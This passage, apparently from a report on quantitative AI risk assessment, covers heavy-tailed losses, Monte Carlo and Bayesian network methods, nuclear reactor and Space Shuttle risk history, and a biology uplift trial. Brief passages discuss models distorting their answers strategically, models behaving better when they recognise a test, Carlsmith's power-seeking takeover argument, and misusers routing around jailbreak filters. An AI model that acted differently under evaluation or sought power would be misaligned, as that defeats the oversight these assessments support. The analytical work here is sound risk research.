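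Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much attackers would gain from the best available AI, and its own Cybench score defined "best available". A model that overrates or underrates its own abilities could pass that error into the risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might distort their answers strategically, though the cyber study contains no evidence of this. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the two forecast equally well.

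Cooke's calibration questions could help here, because a language model can answer hundreds of them at almost no cost. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training, or it might repeat answers from its training data. An assessor could use simulated experts to make rough estimates for many scenarios, and save the human panel for the few numbers that most affect the decision. For the hosting company, these might be the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the human and simulated experts disagreed most.

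Real events may eventually test some of the estimates. Murray and colleagues say one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI saturates BountyBench, large enough for firms that track attacks to notice. If AI saturates the benchmark and no such rise follows, the model needs revising. A rise would be harder to interpret, because criminals, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once.

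## Estimating consequences and combining the uncertainties

The hosting company's event tree ends with 0.01 harmful events a year. To turn that frequency into a risk, the assessor has to estimate how much harm an event does. The assessor then has to work out how far the result could be wrong, because every input is uncertain.

### From an accident to a loss

Assessors usually estimate a loss by splitting it into parts. If the agent deletes an online shop's database, for example:

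loss = hours offline × sales lost per hour + cost of rebuilding the data + compensation to the shop's customers

A shop that sells $20,000 of goods an hour loses $600,000 of sales if it is offline for 30 hours. If it also spends $250,000 on rebuilding its records and pays $150,000 in compensation, its total loss is $1 million. A personal blog might lose a few hundred dollars, and a payment company hundreds of millions.

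Assessors need a separate model for deaths, which usually multiplies the number of people exposed by each person's added chance of dying. If the database belongs to a hospital, and delays give each of 2,000 patients an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. Assessors can measure disruption in person-hours without a service.

Anyone who wants a single severity figure has to decide how these harms compare. Wisakanto and colleagues put them on one six-level scale, and an assessor who uses it also accepts its exchange rates between deaths and dollars. The lowest level starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the next at 20 deaths or $200 million, so a death counts the same as $10 million. The fourth level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is only $1 million per death and may be a misprint.

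### Why the average loss can be far above the typical one

Suppose the hosting company's losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median loss is M and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ:

mean = M × exp(σ²/2)

If the loss per accident is lognormal with a median of $1 million and σ = 2, the mean loss is $7.4 million. At 0.01 accidents a year, accidents cost about $74,000 a year on average. An assessor who multiplied the frequency by the median loss would get only $10,000.

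The gap comes from the heavy tail, the small share of accidents that cost far more than the rest. About 84% of accidents cost less than the mean. The costliest 10%, those above $13 million, account for 76% of the expected loss, and the costliest 1% account for 37%. The average of a few past losses will usually be below the expected loss, because a small record can miss the costliest accidents. For example, a record of ten accidents has a 35% chance of containing none from the costliest 10%.

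The mean also depends heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate from a short record. The median loss is $1 million in each row of this table.

| σ | Mean loss | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 million | $16,000 |
| 2 | $7.4 million | $74,000 |
| 3 | $90 million | $900,000 |

Some distributions have even heavier tails. If the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to 1/x, the mean is infinite. Real losses cannot exceed what people have to lose, so the actual mean is finite, but the estimate of it depends largely on where the assessor sets the limit.

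A limit on liability moves part of the loss to someone else. If contracts cap the company's liability at $100 million per accident, its own average loss (with σ = 2) falls from $7.4 million to $5.6 million. Its customers bear the other $1.8 million, so an assessment that counted only the company's costs would leave out nearly a quarter of the harm.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation, which Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks, can also show how uncertainty in the hosting company's inputs affects the uncertainty in its annual cost. The ranges below are invented, and each input has a lognormal distribution.

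| Input | Best guess | 90% range | Annual cost if only this input varies | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attempts per year | 2 | 0.67 to 6 | $25,000 to $220,000 | 22% |
| Check's miss rate | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | $37,000 to $150,000 | 9% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | $25,000 to $220,000 | 22% |
| Average loss per accident | $7.4 million | $1.5 million to $37 million | $15,000 to $370,000 | 47% |

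When all four vary independently, the average annual cost has a median of $74,000 and a 90% range of about $7,000 to $770,000. Its mean is about $200,000, nearly three times the figure from the best guesses, because high values raise the cost more than low values reduce it. For example, if the average loss is five times the best guess, the annual cost rises by about $296,000, but if it is a fifth of the best guess, the cost falls by only $59,000.

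These results describe the assessor's uncertainty about the company's long-run average cost, although the cost in a typical year is zero. To show both this uncertainty and the random variation from year to year, the analyst can run one simulation inside another. Each pass of the outer loop draws a set of possible rates, and the inner loop simulates many years of accidents at those rates to produce one exceedance curve. Together, these curves form the family that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

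Estimating the mean annual cost of rare accidents with heavy-tailed losses takes a great many simulation runs. With every rate fixed at its best guess, 10,000 simulated years contain only about 100 accidents, and the standard error of the estimated mean is about 74% of the true value. Reducing the error to about 7% takes a million simulated years, so a reviewer should ask how many runs produced a reported mean.

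### Sensitivity analysis

The last two columns of the table are a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each input affects the result. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the average loss. The company would therefore learn more from insurers' records of past losses than from further tests of the permission check.

Halving any of the four inputs would halve the annual cost, so the choice of safeguard depends on which input is cheapest to reduce, which is not always the most uncertain one.

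Varying the inputs does not test the structure of the model. In the hosting company's original event tree, a perfect reviewer would prevent every accident, but in the fault tree, where wrong labels can make both safeguards fail, a more attentive reviewer barely helps. Jackson and colleagues suggest in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts build several models with different assumptions and compare the results. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but the same ranking of safeguards, which is often enough to choose a safeguard. The company's two models give reviewer training different ranks, so the company should find out how often labels are wrong before it pays for the training.

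### Bands instead of distributions

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because many assessors have too little evidence to choose a distribution. Besides the six severity levels, their framework has nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. A lookup table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar matrix in the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

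The hosting company's typical loss of $1 million is too small for the lowest severity level, but its tail is not.

| Loss | Frequency | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $200 million | 1 in 830 years | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| $200 million to $7 billion | 1 in 25,000 years | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Over $7 billion | 1 in 21 million years | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bands are quick to use, and assessors can apply them to harms for which nobody has data. The framework gives reference examples, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the third severity level, so that assessors interpret the levels similarly. Bands also show that the estimates are rough, which a smooth curve can hide.

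But bands discard a lot of information. The fourth severity level runs from 40,000 deaths to 3.5 million. Two scenarios in that level and the same tenfold likelihood band get the same risk level, even though one can have almost 900 times as many expected deaths as the other. Small differences can also matter too much at the edge of a band. If the accidents in the top row were 20% rarer, their risk level would drop from 3 to 2. The published likelihood table also has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

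Multiplying probability bands produces a wider band. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their product could be between one in a million and one in a thousand. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless they share a cause. If the steps are independent and every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of products span a factor of about 46, instead of 1,000. An assessor needs a distribution for each step to calculate this narrower range. Bands are good enough for deciding which scenarios deserve more work, but an assessor making a close decision about one scenario needs a distribution.

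### Bayesian networks

An event tree becomes unwieldy when many conditions influence one another. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to estimate whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past an intolerable level. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

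Each variable in the network is a node with a few possible states, and arrows run from causes to effects. A node with arrows pointing to it needs a conditional table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. This invented table has two causes:

| AI writes expert-quality phishing | Filters keep up | Probability of a sharp rise in victims |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
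| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 5% |
| No | No | 20% |

Suppose the assessor initially gives AI a 30% chance of writing expert-quality phishing and the filters a 60% chance of keeping up. Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives a 20% chance of a sharp rise.

Now a red team, a group that tests the model by trying to misuse it, reports that the model writes expert-quality messages. Suppose red teams report this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance of a sharp rise in victims increases to 30%. The network also works backward. If victims rise sharply and no red team has tested the model, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 30% to 61%.

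The numbers in the tables can come from tests, incident records or experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary dataset and adding real observations to it, much as an assessor updates a beta distribution with test results. They would base the size of that dataset on the expert's confidence. Cooke's calibration questions would be a better basis, since confident experts can be wrong.

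Evidence about phishing shows why the tables are hard to fill. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also report that recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. The experiment helps estimate how persuasive AI-written messages are, but the rise in attacks is much weaker evidence about AI because phishing could have grown for other reasons.

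The advantage of Bayesian networks over Monte Carlo simulation is that they make dependencies explicit and update every connected estimate when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues prefer them partly because, in their view, simulation typically needs established historical data. But Murray and colleagues ran their simulations on experts' estimates, which a Bayesian network also needs when there is no data.

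The cost is the size of the tables. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that these can grow exponentially. A node with four states and three four-state causes has 4³ = 64 rows with three free probabilities in each, or 192 numbers. With five causes it has 3,072. No expert could estimate that many carefully, so analysts limit the number of causes or use a formula to fill in the table. If any of several causes can produce an effect on its own, and they act independently, the formula can be:

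P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

With this shortcut, an assessor considering five yes-or-no causes estimates 5 numbers instead of 32. The shortcut fails when causes matter only in combination, as when a criminal needs both a convincing message and a working fake website.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop. More phishing may lead companies to improve their filters, which may then reduce phishing, but the network cannot have arrows in both directions between the two variables. The analyst can get around this by copying each variable for every period, so that phishing this quarter affects filters next quarter. This requires more tables, along with estimates of how quickly each side reacts.

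### Multiplying many uncertain steps

Correlation can greatly change a product of probabilities. Suppose an assessor thinks each of six steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely, so that each step averages 50%. If the six values are independent, their product averages 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If a single unknown fact makes all six high or all six low, the product averages (0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶)/2, or 27%.

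Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper gives a reason to expect positive correlation between the inputs to an AI risk assessment, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They say that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. But estimating every correlation is seldom practical, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

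The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known estimate of this form in 2021. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it above 10%. His argument has six premises:

1. People become able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
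4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do serious damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe.

If all six premises had the same probability, 61% each would give a combined probability of 5%, and 68% each would give 10%. A modest increase in the probability of every premise can therefore double the result.

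Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and they may forget that later steps are conditional on earlier ones. Barrett and Baum's six conditions carry the second risk too. The list of premises also covers only one attempt. If each of ten AI systems independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

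One reply is that splitting an event into steps does not lower its probability if the conditional probabilities are right. A 60% step can be split into two steps of about 77% each without changing the total. The bias appears when an assessor gives both new steps 60%. People who judge the whole chain by intuition can also overestimate its probability, because they tend to overlook how much a single unlikely step reduces the product.

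*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, contains a small test of the objection. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's argument, which assumed the invention of artificial general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control system, while their direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The step-by-step estimates were lower, as the critics would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. This is weak evidence that the bias is small, since people who answer both questions in one survey may adjust one answer to fit the other.

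The essay's main claim is that the averages hide a very uneven distribution. In each of 5,000 simulations, the economist picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at least 50%. The geometric mean (the 5,000th root of the product of all the results) was 1.6%. One very low answer makes the product small, because the other answers can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

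The survey implies a risk of catastrophe of roughly 19%, not the 1.6% that the economist presents as the best estimate. Suppose a company thinks its agent is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 40% chance of destroying its records this year. The probability of losing the records is the ordinary average, about 20%. The geometric mean is 2%, and an insurer that charged for a 2% risk would lose money on average. The survey's 19% is also an ordinary average, taken over the products, and independent sampling does not lower it.

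A single result of zero would also have reduced the geometric mean to zero, so the economist changed any answer of 0% to 1%. A larger problem, which the economist acknowledges, is that the method fails when the steps are correlated. Someone who thinks safe goals are hard to achieve may also think an unsafe system is hard to stop, but the simulation combines one person's pessimism about goals with another's optimism about control. This produces too many middling or low products and too few high ones.

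The spread still helps researchers decide what to study. If the risk could be either very low or very high, learning which it is would be more useful than refining the average. In the simulations, the most informative question was whether a misaligned system could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith and the survey's respondents gave their estimates before AI agents were widely used, so neither set of estimates is current.

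## How past risk estimates compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check Carlsmith's estimate against outcomes. But engineers have applied PRA to reactors and spacecraft for about fifty years, and some of the accidents they considered have since happened. Reactors and spacecraft fit the method's assumptions better than AI systems do, so an assessor of AI should not expect to estimate risk more accurately than these engineers did.

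### The Reactor Safety Study

Early estimates of severe reactor accidents were little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 government report described an accident that could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

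The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, directed the three-year study, which cost about $4 million. His team drew event trees for accidents such as a broken cooling pipe, and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Commercial reactors had a short record, so analysts also needed data from similar equipment elsewhere. Paté-Cornell mentions the US Navy's submarine reactors as the best such source for the first nuclear plants.

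The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, that is one meltdown every 200 years. The team thought that few meltdowns would kill many people. It estimated that an average American had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. In the executive summary's charts of deaths, the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. Applying the same factor to the meltdown estimate would give a range from once in 4,000 years of operation to once in 100,000.

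Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found errors in both directions and could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made it too high by not accounting for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But the team had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which may have made the estimate too low. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated", which they blamed on thin data and faulty statistics. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had claimed.

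Lewis and his colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought it could show how accidents might unfold even when data were poor. In January 1979 the NRC accepted much of the criticism, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and supported wider use of PRA (NRC, 1979).

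The nuclear industry thought the reviewers had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc., a consulting firm, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high. But the firm also said that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported the reviewers' main finding. In 1982 another of the firm's reports used near misses in plants' operating records and concluded that the study's estimates had been too low. An industry body then said that this report's figure was 30 times too high.

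NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150 (1990), addressed several of the criticisms. It analysed five plants separately, whereas Rasmussen's team had used two to represent 100. It used structured expert elicitation where data were missing, and carried the uncertainty in each input through to the result. It also analysed fires and earthquakes at two plants. At one of them, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, fires contributed more to the estimated frequency of core damage than all equipment failures and operator errors inside the plant, so the reviewers had been right to doubt the earlier treatment of fires. NRC also had outside experts review a draft, because it planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents.

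Rasmussen later pointed out that the two studies' meltdown estimates were close and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. This agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic was sound than that either estimate was right, because the analysts used similar methods and drew on much of the same experience.

### Counting the meltdowns

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year predicts about one meltdown. Cores have melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The observed rate depends on whether the analyst counts, for example, three accidents or five melted cores.

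| What the analyst counts | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdowns at US plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Melted cores, plus earlier partial melting of fuel | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last row adds the 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. All four rates are three to eight times the predicted rate.

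Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl had a different design and Fukushima was in another country, so the worldwide record may not be a fair test of the team's estimate. For US plants alone, the estimate implied 0.25 expected meltdowns and a 22% chance of at least one, so the US record is only weak evidence against it. For the whole world, it implied an 8% chance of three or more accidents, assuming that accidents are independent. This suggests, but does not prove, that 1 in 20,000 is too low for the world's reactors.

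Fukushima reasonably counts both as three meltdowns and as one accident. The prediction was a rate per reactor, so all three cores belong in the observed rate. But a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three, so they give no more information about how often such accidents start than one reactor would. An analyst who treated the meltdowns as independent would calculate a 0.4% chance of five or more and reject the predicted rate with far too much confidence.

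The choice of which reactors to count was already in dispute before Chernobyl. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the meltdown estimate with the records of three groups: US commercial reactors, water-cooled reactors worldwide, and that worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the estimate could not be too low. Adding naval reactors makes the record longer, but they are smaller and their crews run them differently. The conclusion looks less secure now, because the reactors that melted down at Fukushima were water-cooled.

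Rasmussen's team had considered tsunamis but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. The wave at Fukushima was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for. Adding a branch for tsunamis would have helped only if the analyst had also doubted the design limit.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expect to lose only one.

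The engineers had better evidence. An official responsible for launch safety had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24, and thought that NASA might achieve 1 in 100 with special care. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two Shuttles in that many flights was 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

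The engineers' simple count of similar rockets was much closer to the truth than the managers' official figure. That figure did not come from a PRA, so its error is weak evidence about the method, but it shows why a reviewer should ask how someone arrived at a very low number.

In 2011, NASA analysts used a modern PRA of the Shuttle to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. They put the risk before *Challenger* at about 1 in 10 per flight, ten times what the engineers had thought, and at about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. At a risk of 1 in 10, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights would be 2.5, and NASA lost one. The chance of losing one or none would be 27%, so the estimate is plausible. But the analysts already knew what had destroyed both Shuttles, so their estimate doesn't show whether PRA could have predicted the losses.

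According to the same analysis, the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had fixed its main causes, though each successful flight probably made NASA more confident.

### Ranking weaknesses

Defenders of PRA often value it more for showing which weaknesses to fix than for its absolute numbers. Paté-Cornell says its purpose is to find a system's weak points before an accident and to spend a limited safety budget well.

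Three Mile Island is the best evidence for this view. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances to a reactor's normal operation) contributed a lot to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Six months later, the water supply to the steam generators at Three Mile Island failed, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The match is less remarkable than it may seem, because these categories are broad. Still, regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly breaking, and Rasmussen's study gave them a reason to consider other causes.

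In 1990, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated that 15% of the tiles in the Space Shuttle's heat shield accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failures, partly because of where debris was likely to hit. *Columbia* later broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had damaged the front edge of a wing during launch. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had correctly identified debris as a danger, but they studied only the tiles, and the foam hit a panel that was not one of them.

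A ranking of causes can be right even when the absolute numbers are far off. If every frequency in a fault tree is five times too low, the order of the causes stays the same. But the order can change if only some of the numbers are wrong, and a ranking cannot include a scenario that nobody listed. The Reactor Safety Study ranked fires and tsunamis too low because its estimates were further off for some causes than for others.

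Some decisions also require more than a ranking. The hosting company can use a ranking to decide to correct its agent's labels before it trains the reviewer, but to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use at all, it needs to know roughly how often customers will lose data.

### Testing one input to an AI risk estimate

Analysts cannot score estimates of AI catastrophe risk as they score meltdown estimates, because no such catastrophe has happened. Even a long wait would do little to show which estimates are right. Suppose one model puts the annual risk at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and an assessor initially thinks them equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the assessor should still give the model with the higher estimate a 48% chance of being right.

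Some of the inputs are easier to test. One input to a model of biological misuse is how much AI helps people without training do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, run from June to August 2025. The 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions each in a laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model the key steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

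Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models' effect could have been anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

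In the cell culture task, 69% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The effect on a whole project could exceed 2.62, because if AI made each of three successive steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

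Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected outside forecasts from 77 people after the trial had started but before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Median forecast without language models | Median forecast with language models |
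|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is strong evidence against the forecast that 27% of the group with language models would succeed. If that had been the true success rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. The evidence against the 12% forecast for the group without language models is much weaker, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices could do with AI in eight weeks, but they may have been right about how much it helps. They expected language models to make success 2.25 times as likely, and this ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

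The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were furthest from the results. Specialists may forget how hard a technique is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Surveys like this one could supply the calibration questions that Cooke's method needs, on a subject close to the one the experts have to judge.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered their estimates of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them did not change their answer and nine raised it. A large surprise about one input made only a modest difference to the final estimate. That estimate also depends on who would want to cause an outbreak and whether they could obtain the materials, which the trial did not test.

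The study also has limits as a test of laboratory skill. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for advice. Someone with more time and practice might get more help. Hong and her colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

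The models are also more than a year old. Four new ones came out during the trial, according to a post by one of its senior researchers (METR, 2026). He recommends running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This trial cost $1.9 million, which a large AI developer can afford. An assessor with a risk model should record the model's prediction before each trial, because once the results have gone into the model, the assessor can no longer use them to test it.

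### Checking a model without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues note that validating a risk model requires observing the outcomes the model is meant to prevent. They suggest several partial checks.

*Backtesting* means giving a model only the information available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened. For example, an analyst could use data up to the end of 2024 to predict ten quantities for 2025, such as the number of ransomware attacks on small firms, with a 90% range for each. About nine of the ten true values should fall inside their ranges. If five fell outside and the errors were independent, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, because a well-calibrated model would miss five or more less than 0.2% of the time. Lewis and his colleagues found the same fault in the Reactor Safety Study.

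The analyst has to keep later knowledge out of the test, which is difficult because experts remember what happened in 2025. The outcomes can also be uncertain. If one source estimates the year's damage at $1 billion and another at $3 billion, a predicted range of $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion includes only the second figure. A model that predicts common attacks well may still be wrong about a catastrophe, which could happen in a different way.

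Other checks are for contradictions inside the model. The probabilities of scenarios that cannot happen together should not add up to more than 100%, and the chance of an accident within ten years should not be lower than the chance within one. Jackson and colleagues also suggest repeating the sensitivity analysis with estimates from a different group of experts, to see whether the inputs keep the same order of importance.

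They recommend using *Shapley values* for this, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the expected damage is $1 million, more attackers would raise it to $2 million, more damage per attack would raise it to $3 million, and both together would raise it to $6 million. The extra attackers add $1 million if the analyst includes them first and $3 million if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, $2 million. The extra damage per attack accounts for the other $3 million of the $5 million increase. If a second panel's estimates reversed this ranking, the company would have little basis for deciding which of the two to reduce first.

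A model can pass all these internal checks and still be wrong. For example, a reactor model could have consistent probabilities and a stable ranking of its inputs but omit tsunamis.

An assessor who builds several models may want to combine them. Weather forecasters often do this by giving more weight to models that have predicted well. AI catastrophe models have no track record, so any weights would depend on someone's judgement of which assumptions are most plausible. Jackson and colleagues think disagreement between models is useful in itself, because it shows which assumptions matter most. Agreement is good evidence only if the teams that built the models worked independently, without sharing experts or assumptions.

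## When the system responds to tests, safeguards and estimates

Some dangers from AI change in response to tests and safeguards. People who misuse a chatbot can try something else when its developer adds a filter, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. An assessor can therefore measure every probability correctly and still be wrong about what a safeguard will achieve. By contrast, assessing reactors and Shuttles did not change the likelihood of the fires, tsunamis and falling foam that surprised the engineers who assessed them.

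### Why hardening one route changes the others

To find out what a safeguard is worth, an analyst usually changes its probability in the event tree, leaves the other branches alone and recalculates. Suppose people make n attempts a year to misuse a system. A share qᵢ of the attempts use route i, where each succeeds with probability sᵢ. Then:

successes per year = n × (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ)

A safeguard on route 1 lowers s₁. An analyst who updates only s₁ gets the right total if n, the shares and the other success rates stay the same. But if people respond to the safeguard, some of those numbers change too, and the new total may be wrong.

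Suppose people try to misuse a chatbot 100 times a year. In 80 attempts they use jailbreak prompts, which work 10% of the time. In the other 20 they use stolen accounts with fewer restrictions, which work 5% of the time. Nine attempts succeed. The developer then builds a better filter that cuts the success rate of jailbreaks to 1%. The standard calculation gives 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05, or 1.8 successes a year. But if everyone who used jailbreaks switches to stolen accounts, the result is 100 × 0.05, or 5.

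| Share of route A's attempts that move to B | Successes per year |
|---|---|
| None (the standard calculation) | 1.8 |
| A quarter | 2.6 |
| Half | 3.4 |
| All | 5.0 |

The filter still reduces successes from 9 to 5 a year, but it prevents 4 instead of the 7.2 the analyst predicted. The error also affects the developer's next decision. Using the old shares, the analyst would estimate that a second safeguard, which cuts route B's success rate to 1% as well, prevents only 0.8 successes a year. If everyone has moved to B, it would prevent 4, so the analyst has undervalued it by a factor of five.

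Substitution can make a safeguard harmful. Suppose each success by route A does $1 million of damage and each success by route B does $3 million. Before the filter, the expected damage is $11 million a year. Under the standard calculation, the filter reduces it to $3.8 million, but if everyone moves to B, it rises to $15 million.

The standard calculation can also overestimate the number of successes, because it ignores deterrence as well as substitution. If everyone who used jailbreaks gives up once the filter is in place, there is only one success a year, fewer than the 1.8 it predicts.

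Common-cause failure also makes the branches of a tree depend on each other, but an assessor can measure it by testing the safeguards together. An assessor cannot learn how people will respond to a safeguard from records that predate it, however many there are.

Old records can even lead to the wrong conclusion. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented history of two types of attack. The defender knows only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know all of it.

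| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite attackers and other attackers both succeed more often with attack B than with attack A. But attack A has succeeded four times as often overall, because elite attackers have nearly always chosen it. The defender sees the higher overall rate and strengthens the defences against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

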